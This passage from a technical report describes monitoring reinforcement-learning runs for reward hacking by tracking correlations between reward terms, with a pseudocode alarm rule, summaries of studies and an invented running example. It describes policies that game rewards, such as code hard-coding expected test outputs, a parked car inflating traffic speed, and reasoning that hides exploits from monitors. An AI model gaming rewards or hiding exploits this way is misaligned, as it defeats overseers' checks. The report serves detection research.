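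Running fewer tests reduces the number of false alarms. If the company tests once every ten steps, with recent windows that do not overlap, the expected number of false alarms at 0.1% falls to about one. If it also picks three pairs to test before training starts, the expected number falls to 0.15. Good candidates are pairs that share no gate and in which a known kind of cheating would affect one term much more than the other. The remaining pairs can stay on a dashboard without an alarm.

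### An alarm rule

The rule below for within-prompt correlations combines a moving reference window, a margin for ordinary drift, and standard errors from a bootstrap over prompts. Its settings are starting points that nobody has tested on real training runs.

```
SETTINGS
  recent    = 10 steps      # length of the recent window
  reference = 40 steps      # the steps just before the recent window
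  margin    = 0.10          # change in z to ignore
  threshold = 3.3
  pairs     = short list chosen before training

AT EVERY STEP
  for each prompt and each raw, ungated term:
      subtract the prompt's average from its rollouts' scores
  store the deviations with their prompt identifiers

EVERY 10 STEPS, ONCE 50 STEPS ARE STORED
  for each pair (X, Y):
      if X or Y hardly varies in either window:
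          log "not testable" and go to the next pair
      r_old = correlation of deviations in the reference window
      r_new = correlation of deviations in the recent window
      limit both to the range -0.999 to 0.999
      change = artanh(r_new) - artanh(r_old)
      se     = standard deviation of change over 300 bootstrap
               samples of whole prompts
      score  = max(0, |change| - margin) / se
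      if score > threshold:
          raise an alarm and keep it on until someone reviews it
          save the step, the pair, r_old, r_new, and the rollouts
          that contributed most to the change
```

The function artanh is Fisher's transformation. The limits on r prevent an infinite z when two terms coincide.

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate the correlation between tests and brevity in the running example. The correlation rises slowly from −0.62 to −0.49 during the first 120 steps, then quickly. For simplicity, the standard error is 0.06 throughout, and the reference correlation is the average over the four preceding ten-step windows. The last column shows an exponential average that starts at −0.62 and has a decay of 0.99.

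| Step | Reference | Recent | Change in z | Score | Alarm | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.59 | −0.59 | 0.00 | 0 | No | −0.61 |
| 90 | −0.56 | −0.54 | 0.02 | 0 | No | −0.59 |
| 120 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.04 | 0 | No | −0.56 |
| 130 | −0.51 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 2.1 | No | −0.54 |
| 140 | −0.46 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 4.6 | Yes | −0.50 |
| 150 | −0.37 | +0.05 | 0.43 | 5.5 | Yes | −0.45 |

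The alarm goes off 20 steps after the rapid change begins. At that point the exponential average is still −0.50, which on a chart would look like a continuation of the earlier drift. A test at the 5% level against the first 40 steps, with no margin, would have gone off at step 100, before the rapid change began.

If the correlation then stayed at +0.05, the score would fall to 2.9 at step 160, because the reference window would already contain much of the change. An engineer who looked only at that score would find nothing wrong, although the policy would still be writing the programs that caused the alarm. The rule therefore keeps an alarm on until someone reviews it.

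## What happens to correlations when a reward is gamed

An alarm rule that detects changes in a correlation helps only if gaming changes correlations. Most experiments concern the correlation between a proxy reward and the true reward, which a real training run cannot log at every step. The evidence about pairs of reward terms comes mainly from case reports, few of which give correlations.

### Proxies that stop tracking the true reward

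Designers usually pick a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behavior they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this idea using a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

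In all five environments where the definition was tested, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy, and the correlation broke down after optimization. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | What the proxy gets wrong | Base policy | After optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | −2,280 | −57,380 |
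| Pandemic response | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot | Uses a small reward model in place of a much larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | Pays for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the traffic simulator, the trained policy parks a car on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway then never have to slow down for merging traffic, so the average speed rises. Meanwhile, the commutes of everyone stuck on the ramp grow without limit. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under the base policy contained almost no information about it.

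A theorem in the same paper shows how quickly the initial correlation stops offering protection. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. The formula then guarantees a gain in true reward only while χ² is below about 5.3. At that limit, the states and actions the trained policy visits are on average about 6.3 times as common as they were under the base policy. If r is 0.5, they can be only about 2.3 times as common before the guarantee is lost. Training can easily make a particular answer thousands of times more likely, so a high correlation at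 the start of a run does little to guarantee that true reward will have improved by the end.

The definition doesn't require the correlation to fall, though. A policy that earns less true reward than the base policy is hacking its reward even if the two rewards are still correlated across its own rollouts.

### Gaming while the correlation stays high

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks on nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments: traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped as they gave the policy more parameters.

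To see whether a poor correlation explained the drops, they took two checkpoints for each model size, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. They ran 30 rollouts from each and computed the correlation between proxy and true reward. The correlation was lower at the second checkpoint but still high in most cases. It was negative only in the traffic environment that rewarded speed instead of short commutes. Very highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking and negatively correlated pairs showed the most, but hacking also occurred when the correlation was clearly positive.

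With only 30 rollouts, a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 at a single model size could easily be noise.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues correlated the totals of whole rollouts, while Laidlaw and colleagues correlated individual states and actions. They also assigned the rewards differently in insulin dosing, where Pan and colleagues used the health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Both studies used the same proxy in the traffic environment that rewarded speed, and neither found a healthy correlation there after training.

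The correlation between a proxy and the true reward can stay high when the proxy is gamed, because correlation doesn't depend on averages. Suppose luck, such as light traffic or a mild outbreak, makes the two rewards rise and fall together across rollouts, with a correlation of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the policy then learns a trick that adds 2 to the proxy and subtracts 2 from the true reward in every rollout, the correlation is still 0.80.

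| Rollouts using the trick | Average proxy | Average true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.80 |

The correlation recovers once every rollout uses the trick, because the trick no longer makes rollouts differ from one another. An engineer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see no change. This may partly explain Pan and colleagues' high correlations, but they would have needed checkpoints from the middle of training to tell.

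The example also favors the within-prompt correlation. Among rollouts with identical luck, the correlation would be −1 whenever some rollouts used the trick and others didn't. It would be undefined before any rollout used the trick and after all of them did.

### Sudden or gradual?

An alarm with a moving reference window works best if gaming spreads quickly. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behavior, which they call phase transitions, for four of their nine proxies. They warned that extrapolating earlier trends would miss such changes. In the traffic simulator, for example, smaller models let the controlled car merge, while larger ones parked it.

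These transitions appeared as model size increased from one training run to the next, so they don't show that a correlation would change suddenly within a run. The researchers varied training length only in Riverraid, where the true reward at first rose with the proxy and then fell.

They also tested three detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On each of five tasks, they measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, which would happen half the time by chance. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the COVID task, one scored 45% and another 88%. The detectors didn't use rewards, so we can infer little from their failures about a correlation alarm, except that a detector that works well in one environment may be useless in another.

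Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found much smoother changes in language models. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting policy, this formula fits the gold reward well:

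gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is about 2.7 times as large, so the decline is gradual. It peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, whereas larger policies in Pan and colleagues' simulators often did worse.

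This curve and the covariance law together suggest that the correlation between proxy and true reward could give some warning of a decline, because under that law the true reward starts to fall only after its covariance with the proxy has shrunk to zero. This is an inference, and the covariance failed to predict two real declines in Lu and Jiang's experiments.

In the simplest model, where the proxy is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, a constant correlation would not produce such a decline. The expected gain in true reward is r² times the gain in the proxy, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward is expected to rise 64% as much as the proxy, and it does not fall as the proxy increases. Since the gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors have some other distribution or that another mechanism is involved.

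More recent work on language models doesn't settle how suddenly gaming appears:

- *SimHack* (2026) finds that a policy which rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. The same starting policy can do so at very different times under different training recipes.
- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the onset anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on which bias the researchers planted in the judge.
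- *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes hacking that recedes and then returns when the policy earns too little reward by legitimate means.
- *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports two models whose held-out reward lagged behind their training reward throughout. It calls this a sign of hacking, though ordinary overfitting could look the same.

These findings suggest that a single window length won't suit every run. However, they concern hacking rates and average rewards, so they don't show how quickly a correlation between terms would change.

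### When another term can stand in for the true reward

The company in the running example has reviewers' grades for only a few programs. Under what conditions would the correlation between two logged terms show that one of them had stopped measuring quality?

Suppose terms X and Y each equal the quality of a rollout plus an error, and neither error is related to quality. Then

covariance of X and Y = variance of quality + covariance of the two errors

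Y can stand in for the true reward if the trick that inflates X does not affect Y and Y still varies. In the first row of the table, quality has a variance of 1 and the independent errors have a variance of 0.25 each. In the next two rows, a trick adds a variance of 3 to one or both terms. In the last row, the variance of quality drops to 0.2, and a shared error makes up the lost 0.8.

| Situation | X and Y | X and quality | Y and quality |
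|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaming | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| A trick inflates X only | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| A trick inflates both | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A shared flaw replaces quality | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Gaming can therefore produce decoupling, coupling or no change. Coupling and no change differ here only in whether the shared error adds to the variation in quality or replaces it. Coupling can also occur without gaming, since the correlation between X and Y would also be 0.94 if only the variance of quality rose to 4.

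### A gamed term leaves another behind

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes what looks like decoupling. Verma trained a language model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a correctness score plus a grounding score, which checked the answer against the retrieved passages, minus penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. Around step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had climbed to about 0.50 and grounding stood at about 88%. Verma's explanation is that a wrong answer could still earn the points for good behavior.

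Verma does not report correlations, so the decoupling is an inference. If wrong answers earned the grounding score as easily as right ones, its correlation with correctness would have dropped towards zero. But the grounding score was also approaching its maximum, which alone could have lowered the correlation.

It is also unclear which terms the agent exploited. The text describes an agent that searched a lot, but the table lists about one query at step 1,000, as a penalty on tool calls would encourage. The text also says reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the table already shows the divergence at step 1,000. An engineer choosing a few pairs of terms to monitor in advance could easily have picked the wrong ones.

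*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar split in a system that revised its prompt instead of training the model. After one revision adopted the vocabulary an automated judge preferred, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Wahi reports averages for the two measures but not their correlation. The correlation would have fallen if the new wording mainly helped explanations of wrong findings, but the averages can't show whether it did.

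*Helping or Herding?* (2023) comes closer to measuring this directly. It compares several reward models and finds that they disagree more severely on the outputs of a policy trained against one of them. This is consistent with decoupling, since the policy learns to exploit that model's errors. The other models were not part of the policy's reward, so the result is a good reason to log a second reward model's scores as a held-out measure, but weaker evidence about two terms that training optimizes together.

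### One trick earns two terms

Pan and colleagues' COVID simulator is the clearest candidate for coupling. The proxy combined public health with economic health, which normally conflict because restrictions reduce infections but hurt the economy. Larger models tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before many people needed intensive care. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so one change in behavior improved both terms.

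When only some rollouts used this strategy, the correlation between the two terms would probably have risen. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, but not between these two terms. Early restrictions count as gaming only because the true reward includes a political cost that the proxy ignores, so whether they are a trick is debatable. With a different true reward, the same rise in correlation would indicate good policy.

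The parked car in the traffic simulator may be another case. The designers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, and the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. A parked car doesn't accelerate, and the cars on the highway don't have to brake for it and speed up again. Parking could therefore have improved both the speed and acceleration terms, though this too is only an inference.

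*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a similar problem with a simulated humanoid trained to lift one leg by following a reference motion. The training program increased the size of the motion whenever the tracking error, averaged over all the tracked joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground. Its lifting hip missed the target by about 1 radian, or 59 degrees, but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians because most joints needed to move very little. A check for falls didn't detect the problem either, because the robot stayed upright.

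Both checks controlled the task's difficulty and were not reward terms, and Bora gives no correlations for them. But rewards for this kind of task typically combine a tracking score with a large penalty for falling, so a policy that stands still could score well on both. If the policy stood still in some rollouts and fell while trying to lift the leg in others, the two terms would be positively correlated until falls became rare.

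### Two terms share a flaw

A correlation alarm is least useful when every term contains the same error. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average score from four language models, including itself. Each of the four scored a solution by the log-probability it gave to answering "yes" to a question about it. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics improved at first, then declined with more training while the average score kept rising.

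The simplest explanation is that the evaluators shared weaknesses. Their scores could then have stayed correlated as accuracy fell, but this is again an inference from averages. It is also possible that one evaluator raised the average by itself, and the pairwise correlations might then have revealed the problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores from several judges cannot by themselves rule out a shared error. If an arbitrary amount is added to the true quality of each answer and subtracted from every judge's error on that answer, the scores and their correlations stay the same. Only outside information, such as a reviewer's grade or a reliable test, can distinguish this case from the original.

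Their formulas also show why more agreement isn't always reassuring. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

If four judges have uncorrelated errors, each with variance σ², their average error has a variance of 0.25σ² and their disagreement is 0.75σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average rises to 0.85σ² and the disagreement falls to 0.15σ². The judges agree much more, but averaging their scores removes very little of the error that a policy could exploit.

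Reward models trained in similar ways are especially likely to share errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They used the average score to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, the gold reward eventually declined as the number of answers grew. *Helping or Herding?* finds that groups of reward models are harder to hack than single ones, but can still be hacked through errors that all the members share.

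Length is a familiar shared flaw. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) computed the correlation between reward-model score and answer length within each batch. They then trained a policy with PPO on each of three datasets and compared answers of similar length before and after training to see how much of the improvement came from length.

| Dataset | Correlation of score and length | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
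|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions) | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

A brevity term that fell linearly with length would have had correlations of −0.72, −0.55 and −0.67 with the reward-model score. When the team tried a length penalty of this kind, the reward failed to improve on WebGPT and Stack, which suggests that the reward models had little for the policy to optimize apart from length. Balancing the WebGPT training data by length weakened the correlation to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

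Singhal and colleagues measured these correlations in the reward models and did not track them through training. But a score that depends on length from the first step can be gamed without its correlation with length changing. A baseline measurement would reveal the dependence, but an alarm for sudden changes might never detect it. The strength of the dependence also varies. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports correlations between length and score of only 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for three ordinary reward models.

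A held-out judge might not have caught the problem. Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a score for length alone in place of the reward model. On WebGPT, simulated human judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length score did slightly better than the reward model. But the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on the length score did, but won only 48% of comparisons.

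Sometimes no reward term measures the flaw. Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation, and the robot then walked with its waist jammed against the 45-degree limit at every time step. It earned a higher reward than it did under the corrected policy (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell less often. A correlation alarm would have missed the problem even if the waist angle had been logged, because the angle never varied, but the angle's average would have revealed it immediately.

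## Telling gaming from harmless drift

Gaming and ordinary learning can change a correlation in the same ways, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but does not identify the cause. The best evidence for this is in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026), which shows that even a perfect score can stop predicting success simply because the policy has improved.

### A perfect check that stops predicting success

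Suppose an answer succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M, and a verifier scores only F. A team might check whether the verifier still works by comparing its scores with overall success on the policy's latest answers. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

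Some failures break F, while others meet F but break M. If q is the share of failures that meet F, then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the AUC when successes are compared only with failures that break F, which is the comparison the verifier is meant to make. A_cross is the AUC when successes are compared only with failures that meet F. A perfect verifier gives the same score to everything that meets F, so its A_own is 1, its A_cross is 0.5, and its overall AUC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that meet F. As the policy learns F, q rises and the AUC falls towards chance.

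Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a language model with DPO to give correct answers (M) and put them in a box (F).

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box | 42% | 98% |
| Correct answers | 60% | 65% |
| Correct answers in a box | 30% | 65% |
| Share of failures in a box (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of an exact check for the box | 0.92 | 0.52 |
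| AUC of a learned verifier for the box | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The exact check is a pattern match that makes no mistakes, so its fall cannot mean that it got worse. The learned verifier was also still working after training, with an AUC of 0.995 when successes were compared only with unboxed failures. The change in q alone accounts for about 0.39 of the verifier's 0.41 fall.

The fall can also be sudden. In another task, a model designed rocket engines that had to be feasible and hit a target mass. In one run, q rose from 0.34 to 0.95 in the first 250 of 1,500 training steps. The feasibility verifier's AUC fell from about 0.80 to 0.54, while the share of successful designs roughly tripled. A sudden decoupling alone therefore doesn't show gaming.

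A change in the mix of failures doesn't always lower the AUC. To be feasible, an engine had to be printable and no longer than a given limit. As the policy learned to make printable designs, the share of infeasible designs that were printable but too long rose from under 10% to as much as 93%. The AUC for feasibility stayed at 0.94 or higher because the verifier was good at recognizing designs that were too long.

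#### The same result as a correlation

Cieślak and Łubiński don't report correlations for the box check, but their rates are enough to calculate them. A successful answer is always in a box, so the formula for gated terms applies:

before training: √(0.302 × 0.58 / (0.42 × 0.698)) ≈ 0.77

after training: √(0.647 × 0.02 / (0.98 × 0.353)) ≈ 0.19

The correlation between a perfect format check and success falls by three quarters as the success rate doubles, which a dashboard would show as a severe decoupling.

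When the box and correctness are scored separately, their correlation is roughly 0.2 both before and after training, though the later figure is imprecise because only 2% of answers lacked a box by then. The large fall therefore depends on success including the box by definition, which is another reason to log ungated terms. All of these are pooled correlations at two points in training, and only the second pair relates two separate terms, since the first relates a term to overall success.

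#### The same symptom from real exploitation

Cieślak and Łubiński also describe the opposite case. They trained a design generator directly against the feasibility verifier without limiting the generator's outputs, and it produced values far outside the permitted range. The verifier gave these designs a 0.9999 probability of being feasible, but only 1.8% were. The AUC collapsed here too, so a collapse alone doesn't show whether the policy has learned to satisfy a condition or to exploit the verifier.

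### Retraining the verifier on a false alarm

A team that sees the AUC fall might retrain the verifier on the policy's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that wrote heartbeat-detection programs for a small device. A program had to fit the device's time and memory limits (F) and detect heartbeats accurately (M). The original verifier recognized programs within the limits perfectly. They retrained it in several ways and measured its AUC for the limits on outputs from the untrained policy:

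| Retraining data | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New outputs, labeled by overall success | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| New outputs, labeled by limits | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| New and old outputs, labeled by limits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A verifier trained on labels for overall success learns about accuracy as well as limits. Labeling only whether outputs stay within the limits fixes this, but the trained policy rarely breaks them, so its outputs contain few examples of the violations the verifier must detect. Adding outputs from the untrained policy restored those examples.

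A rule that retrained the verifier on overall success whenever the AUC fell by 0.05 would have triggered in all four settings, although no verifier was faulty. When the verifiers helped choose the best of 16 programs, retraining raised the share of choices that broke the limits from 14.8% to 17.9% on average and lowered the success rate from 53.0% to 49.1%. These verifiers were small, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a language model as the verifier.

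### Six checks before believing an alarm

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The order is a judgment, and no study appears to have tested it on real alarms.

#### 1. Look at the terms' variances

A large drop in one term's variance suggests saturation. In the GSM8K experiment, the typical standard deviation of the learned format score among answers to the same problem fell from 8.6 to 0.02. For two binary terms, the engineer can also compare their correlation to the highest value their pass rates allow. The perfect box check's correlation with success was at that maximum both before and after training, so the pass rates explain the whole fall in correlation.

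Saturation is common. *RuACT* (2026) reports that when a four-billion-parameter model was being trained on medical questions, every sampled answer satisfied the criterion in 36% of question–criterion pairs, and none did in another 25%. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) finds that when all answers to a question get the same score, it is almost always because they satisfy every criterion.

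This check can rule out saturation as the explanation, but finding saturation doesn't rule out gaming, because a policy can reach a term's maximum by gaming it.

#### 2. Rescore a fixed reference set

A scorer can change while the policy stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of language models score the same machine-learning proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. In a training log, the identical scores would look like saturation.

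To detect such changes, the engineer keeps a few hundred old rollouts with their original scores and runs the current scorers on them. The rollouts are fixed, so a new policy cannot affect the result. A deterministic scorer, such as a test runner, should reproduce its old scores exactly. Language-model judges vary between calls, so the set must be large enough to distinguish a real change from noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that rescoring 20 essays detected four of five changes of judge version, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

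Li (2026) built a continuous version of this check in *Who Drifted*. It rescored one of 200 human-labeled answers after every five new answers, and detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 labeled answers and one rescoring per 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

A judge that starts ranking rollouts differently can change the correlations without changing the average scores, so comparing averages is not enough. When Li gave a judge stricter instructions, its average verbosity score moved by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correlation between its old and new scores was 0.60. Some of that disagreement is noise, so it helps to know how closely two runs of the old judge agree on the same rollouts.

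Correlations between reward terms can also depend on how a team calls the judge. Sunkavalli found that when a single call scores several qualities, a common impression influences all the scores, and that using separate calls halved this effect. A team that merged its calls to save money could therefore make its reward terms more correlated.

The reference set should include failures on every term, especially from the starting policy. Otherwise it can't show whether a verifier still detects mistakes that the current policy rarely makes. Rescoring the set can rule out a changed scorer but not gaming, because the old rollouts don't contain the new exploit.

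#### 3. Reweight to the old mix of prompts

Within-prompt correlations avoid most, but not all, effects of the prompt mix. Suppose the rewards for tests and brevity have a correlation of −0.2 on easy prompts and −0.7 on hard ones, with the same variances on both. If half the prompts are easy, the combined correlation is −0.45. If the share of easy prompts rises to 80%, it becomes −0.30, even though the policy's behavior on each kind of prompt hasn't changed.

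To undo this, the engineer sorts prompts by type or difficulty and weights each recent rollout by its group's old share divided by its new share. Rollouts on easy prompts get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those on hard prompts get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the correlation back to −0.45. The engineer should measure difficulty by the starting policy's success rate, since the current policy's rate changes with training.

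*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same idea to split a drop in a model's performance into two parts, one due to changes in the inputs and the other to changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The comparison works only for inputs that occur in both periods. If a new kind of prompt enters training, the engineer has to leave it out of the comparison and examine it separately.

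#### 4. Control for length

Two terms can couple because both have started to depend on length. The partial correlation removes the linear part of this effect:

partial correlation = (ρXY − ρXL × ρYL) / √((1 − ρXL²) × (1 − ρYL²))

Suppose the correlation between two judges' scores rises from 0.40 to 0.62. At first neither score was correlated with length, but now each has a correlation of 0.60 with it. The partial correlation between the scores, controlling for length, is (0.62 − 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ 0.41, so length explains almost the whole rise.

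Whether that is harmless depends on why the answers vary in length. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, or they may be padded or repetitive, as in the UltraFeedback runs. The check also doesn't work if one of the terms measures length, because the formula would divide by zero.

A reward can be faulty in many ways that do not make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run in which the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then fell to 0.698. Response length showed no simple upward trend and the share of correctly formatted answers was stable, but the paper notes that these measurements cannot rule out other faults.

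#### 5. Compare with held-out measures

As with judges that share an error, the training log alone may not be enough to tell gaming from harmless drift. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), three different rules for which accepted answers are really correct fit the same training record but imply different accounts of how correctness changed during training.

The ideal held-out measure is an exact verifier that scores every rollout but doesn't affect training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used one, which showed the gap between proxy and true reward at every step. Most teams need a substitute. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring rollouts with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the policy has never been trained on.

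*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a panel to evaluate two training runs. The weaker training verifier agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgments and the stronger one on 92%. The policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at a score of 0.293 at step 200, while the other was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Even in the stronger verifier's run, the panel rejected some criteria that the training verifier had newly credited.

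The first thing to check is the held-out measure's overall average, because the measure's correlation with a reward term can fall for harmless reasons, as in the GSM8K calculation. The success rate among answers that pass the term can also mislead. In that experiment, correct answers made up 72% of boxed answers before training and 66% afterwards, although the model had become more accurate overall. The first figure was high because the untrained model boxed its correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

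Cieślak and Łubiński also tested whether three statistics computed only from the verifiers' scores, without labels, could predict how much a gate would improve on a plain sum when choosing the best answer. One of them had a correlation of 0.70 with the improvement on the engine task, but this dropped to 0.02 when they added GSM8K.

#### 6. Read rollouts from the quadrant that grew

Each rollout scores above or below its prompt's average on each of two reward terms, so the rollouts fall into four quadrants. If the correlation between tests and brevity has risen, more programs must be either short and successful or long and unsuccessful. The engineer compares each quadrant's share of rollouts in the two windows and reads a random sample from the quadrant that grew most.

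A small random sample of rollouts is often enough to catch an exploit. If an exploit accounts for 10% of the rollouts in a quadrant, a sample of 30 will include at least one example about 96% of the time. Some exploits are also obvious. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

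Language models can help read the outputs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that also had high proxy rewards. The average proxy reward was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, scored the genuine answers 0.78 on average and the exploits 0.34.

Reading a policy's outputs can also miss gaming. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes policies whose written reasoning looks plausible but hides the exploit. For code, running the program on new inputs is safer than trusting the policy's explanation.

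### Two alarms, worked through

Suppose the company in the running example gets two alarms. In the first, the correlation between tests and format falls from 0.47 to 0.16. In the second, at step 140, the correlation between tests and brevity rises from −0.46 to −0.12. The results of the checks are invented.

| Check | Tests and format | Tests and brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Variances | Format's standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.10 | Little change in either term |
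| Reference set | All 200 old programs get their old scores | All 200 old programs get their old scores |
| Old prompt mix | Recent correlation is 0.17 instead of 0.16 | Recent correlation is −0.14 instead of −0.12 |
| Length | Partial correlation still falls, from 0.54 to 0.20 | Not possible, since brevity measures length |
| Reviewers' average grade | Rises from 3.4 to 3.5 out of 5 | Falls from 3.4 to 3.3 out of 5 |
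| Quadrant that grew | Correct layout, below-average tests: ordinary bugs | Short, above-average tests: 8 of 30 print stored outputs |

The first alarm is harmless. The share of programs in the correct layout has risen from 90% to 99%, and the test runner scores programs in the wrong layout as zero. If the programs are otherwise unchanged, this rise alone lowers the correlation from 0.47 to 0.16. A format check that had become too lenient would also have passed nearly everything, but the reference set contains 40 old programs in the wrong layout, and all 40 still fail the check.

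The quadrant that grew fits this explanation. Weak programs that used to have the wrong layout now have the correct one, so the share of programs with the correct layout but below-average test results rises from about 39% to 49%. The company can stop testing this pair until format starts to vary again.

The second alarm still stands after the first three checks, and the fourth doesn't apply. The reviewers' grades are inconclusive because the average fell by 0.1, which could easily be chance. With 40 grades in each window and a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.22.

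The quadrant of short programs with above-average test scores has grown from about 17% to 23% of rollouts. The engineer reads 30 programs from it and finds that eight contain a list of expected outputs. When the company runs all 30 on new inputs, those eight fail every test, while the other 22 pass most of them. The policy is therefore gaming the tests in roughly 6% of its rollouts. Even if each of those programs deserved a grade 2.5 points lower, the overall average would fall by only 0.15, which is too little to detect with 40 grades. If all 30 programs had worked on the new inputs, the policy would probably have just learned to write shorter code, though the first five checks would have given the same results.

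## Testing whether the alarm comes in time

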